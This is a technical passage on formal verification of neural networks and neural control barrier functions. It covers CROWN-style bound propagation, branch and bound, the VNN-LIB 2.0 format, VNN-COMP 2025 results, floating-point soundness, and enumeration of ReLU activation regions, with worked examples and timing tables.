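The smallest value on the box is −0.5, the true minimum. The two relaxed neurons cancel because the method substitutes their formulas in x1 before putting in any numbers, whereas interval propagation replaced them with numbers first.

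The upper lines require the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. CROWN computes these bounds by starting the same backward pass at each hidden neuron, so the number of steps through layers grows roughly with the square of the network's depth.

### Optimised slopes: α-CROWN

An upper bound on y uses the lower lines, and there the slopes matter:

y ≤ 1 − α1·x1 + α2·x1 − x2.

A common rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l, and to 0 otherwise. If x1 ranges over [−0.3, 0.5] instead, then α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, and the bound is 1 − x1 − x2, which reaches 0.8 at x1 = −0.3 and x2 = 0.5. The true maximum is 0.5.

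α-CROWN treats the slopes as parameters and improves them by gradient steps, much as one trains a network. At x1 = −0.3, lowering α1 or raising α2 lowers the bound, and once the slopes are equal it is exactly 0.5. Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimising at any time without becoming unsound. The slopes also affect the ranges of hidden neurons in deeper networks. Tuning everything together can therefore beat the linear program, if that program keeps its triangles fixed.

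### Branch and bound with split constraints

For a single diamond, linear bounds with good slopes are exact on any box. A small extension breaks them. Suppose we want to prove that the diamond lies in the diagonal strip where s(x) = 1 − |x1 + x2| is nonnegative. It is enough to show that s(x) ≥ b(x), or

d(x) = |x1| + |x2| − |x1 + x2| ≥ 0.

This is true everywhere. As a network, d has six neurons, since |x1 + x2| adds neuron 5 with p5 = x1 + x2 and neuron 6 with p6 = −x1 − x2. But on the square [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5], the best lower bound from the triangles is −1, because at x = 0 they permit z5 = z6 = 0.5 while the other four outputs are zero. Neither changing the slopes nor solving the linear program improves this bound.

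Branch and bound splits such a problem into smaller ones, computes a bound for each, discards those with a nonnegative bound and splits the rest again. It can split the input box or split on whether a neuron is active. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits the input for smaller networks and splits on neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to the tool descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected.

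Splitting the box never finishes here because, however small the pieces, some box [0, h] × [−h, 0] touches the origin and has a lower bound of −h. Splitting would eventually prove the weaker property d(x) ≥ −0.01.

Splitting on neuron 5 settles the question with two cases. Take the active case, where x1 + x2 ≥ 0. The box still contains states that violate this constraint, so the range of p6 over the box is still [−1, 1]. β-CROWN builds the constraint into the bound by means of a multiplier β ≥ 0. Because p5 is nonnegative in this case, adding β·p5 can only raise a quantity, so

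p6 ≤ p6 + β·p5 = (β − 1)(x1 + x2).

With β = 1, the right-hand side is zero and neuron 6 must be inactive. This leaves d(x) = |x1| + |x2| − x1 − x2. The linear lower bounds |x1| ≥ x1 and |x2| ≥ x2 give d(x) ≥ 0, and the inactive case follows by symmetry.

Each split has its own multiplier, and the verifier tunes the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. This runs well on a graphics processor, which can handle many subproblems at once. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports speedups of up to a thousand times over branch and bound with linear programs. The search is complete for ReLU networks, because each path splits a neuron at most once and the network is affine when no unstable neuron is left. However, a network with v unstable neurons can still require 2^v cases. A user can also stop early and keep the bound found so far, in which case the verifier is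 sound but incomplete.

A newer part of the same tool, described in *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, also uses linear constraints to cut away parts of the box that cannot contain a violation and to tighten the ranges of hidden neurons. The developers told the competition's organisers that this more than halved both the number of subproblems and the running time when they verified neural Lyapunov functions.

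Branching on smooth activations and on products needs a different rule, to which a later section returns.

### Which neuron to split: DeepSplit

The choice of which neuron to split can matter more than the quality of the bounds. If the verifier splits d on the sign of x1 first, the bound in each half improves only from −1 to −2/3. A second split on the sign of x2 settles the two quadrants where the signs agree. The other two quadrants still require a split on neuron 5, so the verifier ends up with six cases when two would have been enough.

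Simple rules estimate how much each neuron's own triangle contributes to the output's error and split the neuron that contributes most. DeepSplit also counts the indirect effect of a split, which narrows the ranges of neurons in later layers and so shrinks their triangles. For example, if splitting an early neuron narrows a later neuron's range from [−1, 0.5] to [−0.5, 0.5], the largest gap in the later neuron's triangle falls from 1/3 to 1/4. With many neurons downstream, these indirect gains can outweigh the direct one. A barrier with a single hidden layer has no indirect gains, so DeepSplit should help most with deeper barriers.

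### Constraints across neurons: MN-BaB and GCP-CROWN

The triangles fail on d because they treat each neuron separately. Two inequalities that link three neurons each would have been enough:

z5 ≤ z1 + z3 and z6 ≤ z2 + z4.

The first inequality holds because ReLU(x1 + x2) is never more than ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), and the second holds for the same reason with the signs reversed. Adding the two gives z5 + z6 ≤ z1 + z2 + z3 + z4, which is d(x) ≥ 0, so no split is necessary.

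MN-BaB computes constraints of this kind for small groups of neurons and gives each constraint a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for splits. It then runs branch and bound with the tighter relaxation. Finding the constraints takes time, and a verifier has to choose which of the many possible groups to consider.

GCP-CROWN accepts any linear inequality over the neurons' inputs, their outputs and the variables that record whether each neuron is on. Such inequalities are called cutting planes because they cut off points that the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce. They come mainly from a mixed-integer programming solver, a type of general optimiser that has used cuts in other applications for decades. Its successor BICCOS also derives cuts from cases that branch and bound has already refuted. If no violation exists with neuron 3 on and neuron 8 off, a cut rules out that combination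 everywhere else in the search. PICID similarly uses proofs from Marabou to rule out combinations of neuron states.

α,β-CROWN, which combines all the CROWN variants above, won VNN-COMP 2022. MN-BaB came second, and VeriNet, which uses DeepSplit's rule, came third. According to Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025.

### Writing the property down: VNN-LIB

Verifiers share a text format for properties, VNN-LIB, and usually read the network from a separate ONNX file. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation of the property, as an SMT query does, so "unsat" means that the property holds.

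Version 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output. In the competition's benchmarks, teams have worked around this by adding to the network. One team had to add a connection that copies the inputs to the output layer, because its property related inputs to outputs. Another put sines and cosines into the network to check power grid constraints that contain those functions.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a more expressive version in December 2025. A query can now refer to several networks, to networks with several inputs and outputs, and to values inside a hidden layer. The comparison of the strip with the diamond no longer requires a merged network. After a line with the version number, the query could read:

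```
(declare-network diamond
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network strip
  (declare-input W real [2])
  (declare-output S real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] W[0]))
(assert (== X[1] W[1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] -0.5) (<= X[0] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.5) (<= X[1] 0.5)))
(assert (< S[0] B[0]))
```

A query can also state that two declarations refer to the same network, or to networks with the same structure but different weights. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier can then share bounds between the copies. This would suit a discrete-time barrier condition, which applies the same b to the current and next states.

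The grammar permits products of variables, so a query can describe the unsafe set of the Darboux benchmark, x1 + x2² ≤ 0, without a polygon:

```
(assert (<= (+ X[0] (* X[1] X[1])) 0.0))
```

However, there are no sines, exponentials or divisions. A given tool may also be unable to answer a well-formed query. Some features, including nonlinear arithmetic, are optional, and version 2.0 includes a standard way for a tool to report which ones it supports. There is also no notation for a network's gradient. Roy and colleagues mention proposals to add network derivatives and a common format for proofs.

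### VNN-COMP 2025

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for these tools, shows fairly well what they can do. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The organisers ran the tools on cloud computers of equal price, on 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" earned 0. The best tool on each benchmark then received 100 points, and the others received a proportional score.

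The organisers calculated two sets of scores, judging counterexamples more strictly for one than for the other. The table gives both for the regular track, along with the results on cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates.

| Tool | Main method | Score, strict | Score, with tolerance | cersyve: proved / refuted / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 6 / 6 / 0 |
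| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 4 / 6 / 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2 / 6 / 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 987.2 | 954.6 | 6 / 5 / 1 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 / 3 / 0 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 740.8 | did not enter |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 529.0 | 0 / 6 / 0 |

The maximum was 1,600, so with the tolerance, α,β-CROWN was best or tied for best on every regular benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the leading tools are converging on linear bound propagation and branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

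Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become much faster since Reluplex, which ran for 110 hours on a single property and left four networks undecided. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved all 186 queries on these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Better algorithms account for only part of the difference, because the hardware was also much faster.

Cersyve, the benchmark closest to barrier certification, covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. For each task, a single ReLU network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters combines the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics. A verifier must check whether the certificate respects the safety constraint and keeps its safe set invariant throughout a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 scored queries. NeuralSAT, PyRAT, NNV and SobolBox each refuted more certificates than they proved,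 and CORA gave one wrong answer.

An extended benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns a neural Lyapunov function and a neural controller for a quadrotor with six state variables. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations, which removes all the trigonometric functions. Only α,β-CROWN has a result on this benchmark, proving 68 of the 80 queries and refuting the other 12. These results concern the substitute network, and applying them to the real quadrotor requires an error bound, as with any learned model.

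*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the next edition, held in Lisbon. Roy and colleagues had expected it to include the first benchmarks in the new version of VNN-LIB.

### Soundness in floating-point arithmetic

The arguments above concern exact real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers near 10^8 are 8 apart, so (−10^8 + 10^8) + 1 is 1, while −10^8 + (10^8 + 1) is 0. The order of additions therefore affects the result, and different processors may add in different orders.

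Verification can be unsound in two ways. The network that runs in practice may differ from the real-valued function that the verifier analysed, and the verifier's own bounds may be wrong because it computed them with rounding. Roy and colleagues write that many existing verifiers are unsound in the first way, and cite Jia and Rinard, who exploited numerical error to attack verified networks.

In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples that a tool had found on one machine no longer violated the property when the organisers ran them on another, because of rounding. The organisers therefore also published scores for which they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 10^(−6).

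The difference shows up in SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples in all 50 regular queries. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found counterexamples for all 50. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA 18. These results earned points under the strict rule, but with the tolerance NeuralSAT lost 1,800 points for them and CORA lost 2,700. We can't tell from the scores how many of these errors come from rounding and how many from ordinary bugs.

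Some wrong answers came from an unsound method rather than from rounding. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and reports "unsat" when it finds none, which its developer describes as unsound. It gave 437 wrong answers in the regular track when the organisers applied the tolerance.

Tools handle rounding differently. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit precision, but the higher precision only reduces rounding errors and does not bound them. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query explicitly uses either a floating-point type or the type "real", as the example above does. With "real", the verifier is allowed to ignore rounding, so its answer may be wrong for the network as it actually runs.

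Rounding in the deployed network, the first risk, matters less than usual for a barrier certificate, because the barrier appears only in the proof and does not have to run on the vehicle. The conditions apply to the real-valued function with the given weights. A neural controller and a control barrier function that filters the vehicle's inputs do run on the vehicle, so their rounding matters too. The verifier's own rounding matters in every case. A simple precaution is to prove b(x) ≥ 0.001 instead of b(x) ≥ 0, provided that the margin is larger than any error rounding could have caused.

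### The sign conditions on boxes

The sign conditions on the initial and unsafe sets are already input-output relations. One query covers the box-shaped initial set of the Darboux benchmark. The benchmark's unsafe set is curved, and boxes can cover it instead of the polygon that Reluplex needed. Smaller boxes reduce the margin that the barrier must have.

For the diamond inside the disc of radius 3, the four earlier queries become four boxes in the state space [−4, 4] × [−4, 4]. One is [1.5, 4] × [−4, 4], and the others are its counterparts on the other three sides. Interval bounds prove all four without splitting.

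The same bounds can sort a whole state space. Cut it into boxes and compute a lower and an upper bound on b for each:

- If the lower bound is positive, the box lies inside the claimed safe set, away from its boundary.
- If the upper bound is negative, the box lies outside.
- Otherwise the boundary may pass through the box.

The square [−0.25, 0.25] × [−0.25, 0.25] is inside the diamond, with b at least 0.5. The box [−0.5, 0.5] × [1.1, 2] is outside, with b at most −0.1. The box from the start of this section, with b between −0.5 and 0.5, contains part of the boundary. The third condition, on the Lie derivative, has to hold only in boxes that contain part of the boundary.

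## What the barrier condition asks that network-only verifiers cannot express

A verifier must still prove the Lie derivative condition in the boxes that the boundary may cross, but most tools built for networks cannot express it. Zhang and colleagues claimed in 2023 that SMT solvers, output reachable-set methods and input-output verifiers are all "not directly applicable" to neural control barrier functions, because a proof must cover the network and the nonlinear dynamics together.

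Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Their own algorithm starts with linear bounds on the network, which it uses to find the boxes that the boundary crosses. The SMT solver they cite is iSAT, and Zhao, Zeng and colleagues had already verified neural barriers with a version of it in 2020, though only for systems without a free input. Still, the difficulty is real and comes from five features of the condition, some much easier to get around than others.

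### The gradient is not an output

Even tight bounds on the value of b do not determine its gradient. Suppose we add a zigzag in x1 to b, with height 0.001 and slopes of 2 and −2. The value of b changes by at most 0.001, but the first entry of its gradient changes by 2, which can turn a positive Lie derivative negative.

The gradient is a formula in the same weights as b, so one could treat it as a second network. For a barrier with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and output weights v_j, this works well:

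∂b/∂x_i = Σ_j v_j · W_ji · (1 − tanh²(p_j)).

The gradient of a tanh network with one hidden layer is itself a network with one hidden layer and the unusual activation 1 − tanh². With two hidden layers, the gradient contains products σ′(p)·σ′(q), where p and q are pre-activations in different layers that both depend on the state. CROWN's backward pass replaces each neuron by a line in one variable and has no rule for such products. Vertovec and colleagues therefore say that standard linear bound propagation cannot bound the gradient, and they add a rule for products.

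The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its kink, so it takes both values on any box that the kink crosses, however small the box is. Splitting the box tightens the bounds on a tanh gradient, but not on a ReLU gradient at a kink.

Discrete-time conditions, such as the k-inductive ones, do not use the gradient. In the simplest case, *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) requires, in the sign convention used here, that if b(x) ≥ 0, then b(x⁺) ≥ 0 at the next state x⁺ under every disturbance. If a ReLU network computes x⁺, that network followed by b is a larger ReLU network, and any tool for input-output relations can check the condition. The result does not carry over to a discretized continuous-time system unless one also bounds what the state can do between steps.

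### The gradient is multiplied by the dynamics

Bounds on the gradient would not be enough, because the Lie derivative multiplies each entry of the gradient by an entry of f, and both vary with the state. For b(x) = 1 − x1² − x2² and dx1/dt = −x1, the first product is (−2·x1)·(−x1) = 2·x1², which is never negative. When x1 is in [−0.5, 0.5], the exact ranges are [−1, 1] for the gradient entry and [−0.5, 0.5] for the dynamics. Multiplying these ranges gives [−0.5, 0.5], which allows b to fall, because the separate ranges omit the fact that the two factors always have the same sign. Splitting the interval at x1 = 0 fixes this example, but in general the verifier needs many splits, or bounds that keep both factors as functions of the state.

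The usual query language cannot express the product either. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, observe that off-the-shelf network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed logical form. They call verification against nonlinear specifications "a notoriously neglected topic".

Their own tool handles polynomial constraints on ReLU networks. It encloses the nonlinear parts in linear approximations, passes the resulting queries to an ordinary verifier, and uses exact SMT reasoning where a counterexample remains possible. The network is a controller, and the constraint comes from a separate logical proof that a class of control decisions is safe. The tool proves that the network's decisions always stay within that class, which gives safety for unlimited time. The constraint involves only the network's output,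 so the tool removes the restriction to linear constraints but does not provide the gradient of a neural barrier.

### The check applies only where b(x) = 0

Network verifiers usually take a box as their input set. The boundary of a neural barrier is a surface that the network defines, and it may be curved or have many facets. In *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider this surface hard to describe exactly, so they cover it with boxes. Each box also contains states off the boundary, where the boundary condition does not apply and may fail.

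A verifier that requires L_f b ≥ 0 on whole boxes will always reject the Darboux polynomial b(x) = 12·x2² − 8·x1² + 10·x1 − 5, however the boxes are chosen, although it is a correct barrier. Its Lie derivative is −2·x2·b(x), and the point (1, 0.5) lies on its boundary. Just above that point, at (1, 0.51), b is about 0.12 and L_f b is about −0.12. Any box around (1, 0.5) contains states like this, where L_f b is negative.

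A margin solves the problem. For the diamond b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2| with dx1/dt = −x1 and dx2/dt = 0.8 − x2, the Lie derivative is at least 0.2 − b(x) wherever the gradient exists, so it is positive in every box where b stays below 0.2. A reasonably fine cover of the boundary contains only such boxes.

If L_f b were an output of the network, a VNN-LIB query could also express the violation itself, b(x) = 0 and L_f b(x) < 0, because the format accepts constraints on several outputs at once. The shape of the boundary is therefore an obstacle mainly because the Lie derivative is not among the outputs.

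### For every state, some input

A verifier normally searches for one assignment of numbers that violates a property. A control barrier function needs only some suitable control input at each state, so a violation is a state at which every input fails. Testing one input at a time can never establish that. The query must have the form "there exists a state such that, for all inputs, the condition fails", but the SMT queries in earlier work on neural barriers contain no "for all".

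Fixing a controller removes the input from the formula, but it also changes the question. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which an aircraft flies past a tree trunk of radius 0.2 at speed 1. The state consists of the position (x1, x2) and the heading ψ:

dx1/dt = sin ψ, dx2/dt = cos ψ, dψ/dt = u.

They trained a barrier with 32 ReLU neurons alongside the nominal controller

u = −sin ψ + 3·(x1·sin ψ + x2·cos ψ)/(0.5 + x1² + x2²).

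dReal rejected the pair and returned the state (−0.20, 0, −0.73), where b is 0.0033. At this state the controller turns at a rate of about 1.4, and the rate of change of b is −1.30. With u = 0, the rate is 0.0095, so flying straight on is already safe there.

These figures imply that L_g b is about −0.93. Every input below about 0.01 therefore keeps b from falling, including any turn in the opposite direction. To two decimals, the aircraft is at the edge of the trunk and flying away from it, and b falls only because of the controller's turn. The counterexample correctly shows a problem with this controller, but it is a false alarm about the barrier. A safety filter could keep the controller and override it at such states. (The run-time table in the same paper has dReal exceeding six hours on a barrier of this size, so the counterexample may come from a different run.)

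A better way to remove the input is to compute the best one. Because u enters linearly, limits of the form |u_j| ≤ m_j give

sup over u of L_g b(x) u = Σ_j m_j · |(L_g b(x))_j|.

The right-hand side no longer contains u. In the aircraft example, a limit of 1 on the turn rate would let b rise at up to about 0.94. Hu and colleagues use an explicit expression of this kind. Earlier work checked every corner of the input box, and a box with ten inputs has 1,024 corners. For inputs limited by general linear constraints, Farkas' lemma also eliminates u, but it adds variables.

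The verifier has to make this substitution at each state separately. If it picks one input for a whole box and L_g b changes sign inside that box, the condition it checks is stricter than necessary, because an input that raises b on one side lowers it on the other. Smaller boxes usually help when the barrier is smooth, since L_g b is close to zero near the sign change and the input has little effect there. They may not help with a ReLU barrier, where L_g b can jump from −1 to 1.

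### A ReLU barrier has no gradient at its kinks

The diamond shows what such a jump can hide. Zhang and colleagues pair it with the system

dx1/dt = x1 + u, dx2/dt = −x1 + 5·x2

and an unlimited input. Near the top corner (0, 1), the boundary has two sides:

- On the right, where x1 > 0, the gradient is (−1, −1) and b changes at the rate −u − 5·x2. The input is safe if u ≤ −5·x2.
- On the left, where x1 < 0, the gradient is (1, −1) and b changes at the rate 2·x1 + u − 5·x2. The input is safe if u ≥ 5·x2 − 2·x1.

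At the corner these limits become u ≤ −5 and u ≥ 5, which is the conflict that a check of the gradient misses.

If the state starts on the right side at (0.1, 0.9), the weakest safe input, u = −5·x2, keeps b at zero while the state slides up the edge to the corner, which it reaches after about 0.02 time units. There x2 grows at rate 5 whatever the input is, so the state leaves the diamond.

A stronger input would not have helped. Inside the diamond, x1 is at most 1, so whenever x2 is above 0.2, its rate of change, −x1 + 5·x2, is positive and x2 grows until the state leaves the diamond. Likewise, when x2 is below −0.2, it falls until the state leaves. These two regions make up 64% of the diamond's area, so for most starting states in the diamond, no controller can keep the system safe.

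A kink is harmless when a single input satisfies the conditions on both sides. At the right corner (1, 0), L_g b is −1 on both sides. The upper side requires u ≤ 0 and the lower side requires u ≤ −2, so u = −2 satisfies both.

Kinks are much easier to handle when the controller is fixed. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues consider systems with locally Lipschitz dynamics and no free input, and assume that b is zero exactly on the boundary of the claimed set. They prove that the set is invariant if and only if L_f b ≥ 0 on the boundary in each linear region that the boundary passes through or runs along. The check uses that region's gradient and includes boundary points on the region's edges.

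This check correctly rejects every continuous controller for the diamond. The top corner belongs to both the left and the right region, and the controller's single value there cannot be both at most −5 and at least 5. If the input is left free, a verifier that treats the regions separately can choose a different input in each and miss the violation.

One shortcut is to define the slope of ReLU at its kink as 0 or 1, as training software does. Ren and colleagues object that this is not a rigorous basis for proving invariance, and name the method of Hu and co-authors as one that relies on it. The diamond shows why it matters. In the four-neuron network, either choice makes the slopes of neurons 1 and 2 cancel at the top corner. The gradient comes out as (0, −1), so L_g b is 0 and L_f b is −5, and the check happens to find the violation. But a network can also compute |x1| as

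2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + 4) + 4,

which is correct for x1 ≥ −4. At x1 = 0 the slope of this expression is −1 or 1, depending on the choice. L_g b is then nonzero, and the check finds no violation. The two networks compute the same function on the whole region of interest, so the verdict depends only on how somebody wrote it down.

Zhang and colleagues handle kinks, where the gradient is undefined, by replacing the gradient with the cone of directions that do not leave the set. This adds separate checks wherever linear regions meet.

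### Which verifiers can state which condition

The table applies to the tools in their original form. "Fixed controller" also covers systems that have no input.

| Condition | Reluplex, Marabou | dReal, Z3, iSAT3 | Reachable sets | Input-output verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of b on a box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign of b on a curved set | After enclosing it in a polygon | Yes | After covering it with simpler sets | After covering it with boxes |
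| Discrete-time condition, with a ReLU network as the dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lie derivative, smooth barrier, fixed controller | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lie derivative, smooth barrier, free input | No | After substituting the best input | No | No |
| Lie derivative, ReLU barrier, fixed controller | No | Yes, region by region | Only exact stars with linear dynamics | No |
| Lie derivative, ReLU barrier, free input | No | Not at the kinks | No | No |

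Z3 needs a further qualification, since it accepts only polynomial dynamics and activations that it can express exactly.

The 2023 claim holds for general SMT solvers only when the input is free. With a fixed controller, their limitation is speed. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on the Darboux benchmark, dReal verified a ReLU barrier with 20 neurons in 0.36 seconds, slightly faster than their own method. It needed 1.27 seconds for 32 neurons and gave no answer within three hours for 64. Z3 finished only one of the 14 Darboux networks. On a system with eight state variables, both solvers ran out of time with just eight neurons.

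For a spacecraft barrier, they list both solvers as not directly usable. They give no reason, but they trained that barrier with a model predictive controller, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, so it has no simple formula to put into a query.

Vertovec and colleagues ran dReal on barriers with tanh neurons. It verified two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, in 635 and 1,820 seconds, and timed out on another network of the same size and on a larger one. Since dReal had failed on a single layer of 64 ReLU neurons, these two successes suggest that the form of the query matters as much as the number of neurons.

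The claim that input-output verifiers cannot express the barrier condition was closer to the truth in 2023 than it is now. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that year that such a verifier can check the condition once someone encodes the dynamics and the controller as networks. They objected, correctly, that the approximation error rules out exact verification. But a safety proof only has to be sound, and it stays sound if it includes a bound on the error.

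Newer verifiers also accept more than plain networks. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe the part of α,β-CROWN that verifies properties of the form h(x) > 0 on a region, where h can combine any supported operations, including multiplication, division and sine. If a user writes out the gradient of a tanh barrier and its product with the dynamics as h, the verifier can treat the Lie derivative as a single output.

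The verifier may still fail to prove the property. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, Shi and colleagues raised the share of verified queries from 4% to 60% and left the other 40% undecided. Bounds on a barrier's gradient are often loose too. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the limited scale of existing CROWN-based methods to conservative relaxations of the gradient. For a ReLU barrier with a free input, tighter bounds would not be enough, because the proof also needs a condition that is valid at the kinks.

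## Exact verification of ReLU barriers by enumerating linear regions

Within one activation region, where every neuron stays on or stays off, a ReLU network is affine and its gradient is constant. If S is the set of neurons that are on, then b(x) = w_S · x + r_S. The Lie derivative w_S · f(x) is a weighted sum of the entries of f, so only the dynamics can make it nonlinear. A verifier can therefore list the regions that the barrier's boundary crosses and solve a small problem in each. It must also handle the points where regions meet, because b may not be differentiable there.

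### The tangent-cone condition

The general version of Nagumo's theorem does not need a gradient. It uses the **tangent cone** to the set C where b(x) ≥ 0. A direction z belongs to the tangent cone at x if

lim inf dist(x + τz, C)/τ = 0 as τ falls to 0,

which means that arbitrarily short steps in direction z miss C by a negligible fraction of their length. At a smooth boundary point, the cone is the half-space ∇b(x) · z ≥ 0. For a system with a fixed Lipschitz controller, C is invariant if and only if the velocity lies in the cone at every boundary state.

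Zhang and colleagues worked out this cone for ReLU networks in 2023. C is a union of polyhedra, one for each activation region, and the cone at x is the union of the cones of the polyhedra that contain x. A boundary state therefore passes if, for at least one activation region that contains it, some admissible input u meets two requirements:

1. The velocity f(x) + g(x)u does not carry the state out of the region. If a neuron's pre-activation is zero at x, it must not decrease when the region has that neuron on, and must not increase when the region has it off.
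2. b does not fall: w_S · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0.

Away from the kinks, only the second requirement applies, which is the ordinary boundary condition. The paper proves that b is a valid control barrier function if and only if every boundary state satisfies the requirements that apply to it and C contains no unsafe state.

For example, the diamond b(x) = 1 − |x1| − |x2| = 0 has its top corner at (0, 1). At this corner, the system dx1/dt = x1 + u, dx2/dt = −x1 + 5·x2 has velocity (u, 5). The pre-activations of neurons 1 and 2 are x1 and −x1, so both are zero there.

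- In the region on the right, neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. Staying there requires u ≥ 0. The gradient is (−1, −1), so keeping b from falling requires u ≤ −5.
- In the region on the left, staying requires u ≤ 0 and keeping b from falling requires u ≥ 5.
- The corner also belongs to two degenerate regions, with neurons 1 and 2 both on or both off, in which x1 = 0. Staying there requires u = 0, and b then falls at rate 5.

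No region has a suitable input, so the corner fails, although checking the gradient alone had revealed no problem. The right corner (1, 0) passes because u = −2 is suitable in the region below it.

To enforce the same two requirements on the vehicle, a safety filter has to solve one small quadratic program for every region that contains the current state.

### Listing the regions

A network with 1,024 hidden neurons has 2^1024 conceivable activation sets, and almost all of them are empty or far from the boundary. The 2023 algorithm narrows them down in four steps:

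1. It cuts the state space into boxes and computes linear bounds on b in each. It keeps a box only if the bounds allow b = 0.
2. In each remaining box, interval bounds show which neurons are unstable. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k candidate activation sets.
3. For each candidate, a linear program looks for a state in the box that lies in the region and satisfies w_S · x + r_S = 0. If there is none, the algorithm discards the candidate. It then finds the combinations of surviving regions that meet on the boundary.
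4. It solves a nonlinear program for each region and for each of these combinations.

The boundary of the diamond crosses four regions and has four corners where they meet.

### Removing the control input

To remove the free input u, Zhang and colleagues use Farkas' lemma. Suppose the admissible inputs are those with Au ≤ c. In the interior of a region, a safe input has to satisfy

−w_S · g(x)u ≤ w_S · f(x) and Au ≤ c.

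By the lemma, no such input exists exactly when nonnegative multipliers can combine these inequalities so that u cancels on the left and a negative number remains on the right. The solver can therefore look for an x at which every input fails by searching over x and the multipliers together.

For a single input with |u| ≤ m, the combination is L_f b(x) + m·|L_g b(x)| < 0, which is also the condition that substituting the best input gives. Where several regions meet, each has its own list of inequalities, including those that keep the state in the region. A state is a violation only if every list has such multipliers. For the region to the right of the diamond's top corner, the inequalities are −u ≤ 0 and u ≤ −5. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −5, which is false, so no input works there.

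Often the full program is unnecessary. If inputs are unlimited and g is a constant matrix G, a region is safe whenever w_S · G is not zero. If f is also linear, the remaining regions need only linear programs. Where regions meet, it is enough to find one input that keeps b from falling in any of them. In an example Zhang and colleagues give from another network, trained for the same system as the diamond, four regions meet at a boundary point, where L_g b is −0.0455, −0.053, −0.025 and −0.033. All four are negative, so a sufficiently large negative input raises b in every region.

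### Measured run times

The table shows selected results from 2023. "Listing" is the time to find the regions, and "checking" is the time to verify them.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Boundary regions | Listing | Checking | Total | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 20 | 13 | 0.39 s | 0.04 s | 0.43 s | 0.36 s |
| Darboux | 2 | 64 | 47 | 1.89 s | 0.13 s | 2.02 s | over 3 h |
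| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | 0.8 s | 108 s | over 3 h |
| Darboux | 2 | 2 layers of 512 | 1,150 | 619 s | 0.8 s | 620 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft and tree trunk | 3 | 128 | 5,695 | 170 s | 16 s | 185 s | over 6 h |
| Aircraft and tree trunk | 3 | 2 layers of 64 | 6,545 | 11,730 s | 18 s | 11,749 s | over 6 h |
| Linear test system | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s | 0.0 s | 35 s | over 3 h |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 3 layers of 8 | 270 | 79 s | 10 s | 89 s | not usable |
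| Spacecraft | 6 | 3 layers of 32 | 207,405 | 12,108 s | 1,798 s | 13,906 s | not usable |

The comparison with dReal is fairest on Darboux, which has no control input. For the aircraft, dReal had to check the barrier together with one particular controller.

Finding the regions takes most of the time. The two aircraft networks in the table both have 128 neurons and a similar number of boundary regions, but the one with two layers took 63 times as long. Interval bounds are looser in the second layer, so they leave more neurons unstable and produce many more candidates that have to be ruled out with linear programs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds would shorten the search.

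The number of state variables affects the number of regions even more. On Darboux, the boundary is a curve, which crosses only 548 regions of a network with 1,024 neurons. The spacecraft's boundary is a five-dimensional surface, and the number of regions rose from 270 to 32,937 to 207,405 as the width of the three layers grew from 8 to 16 to 32.

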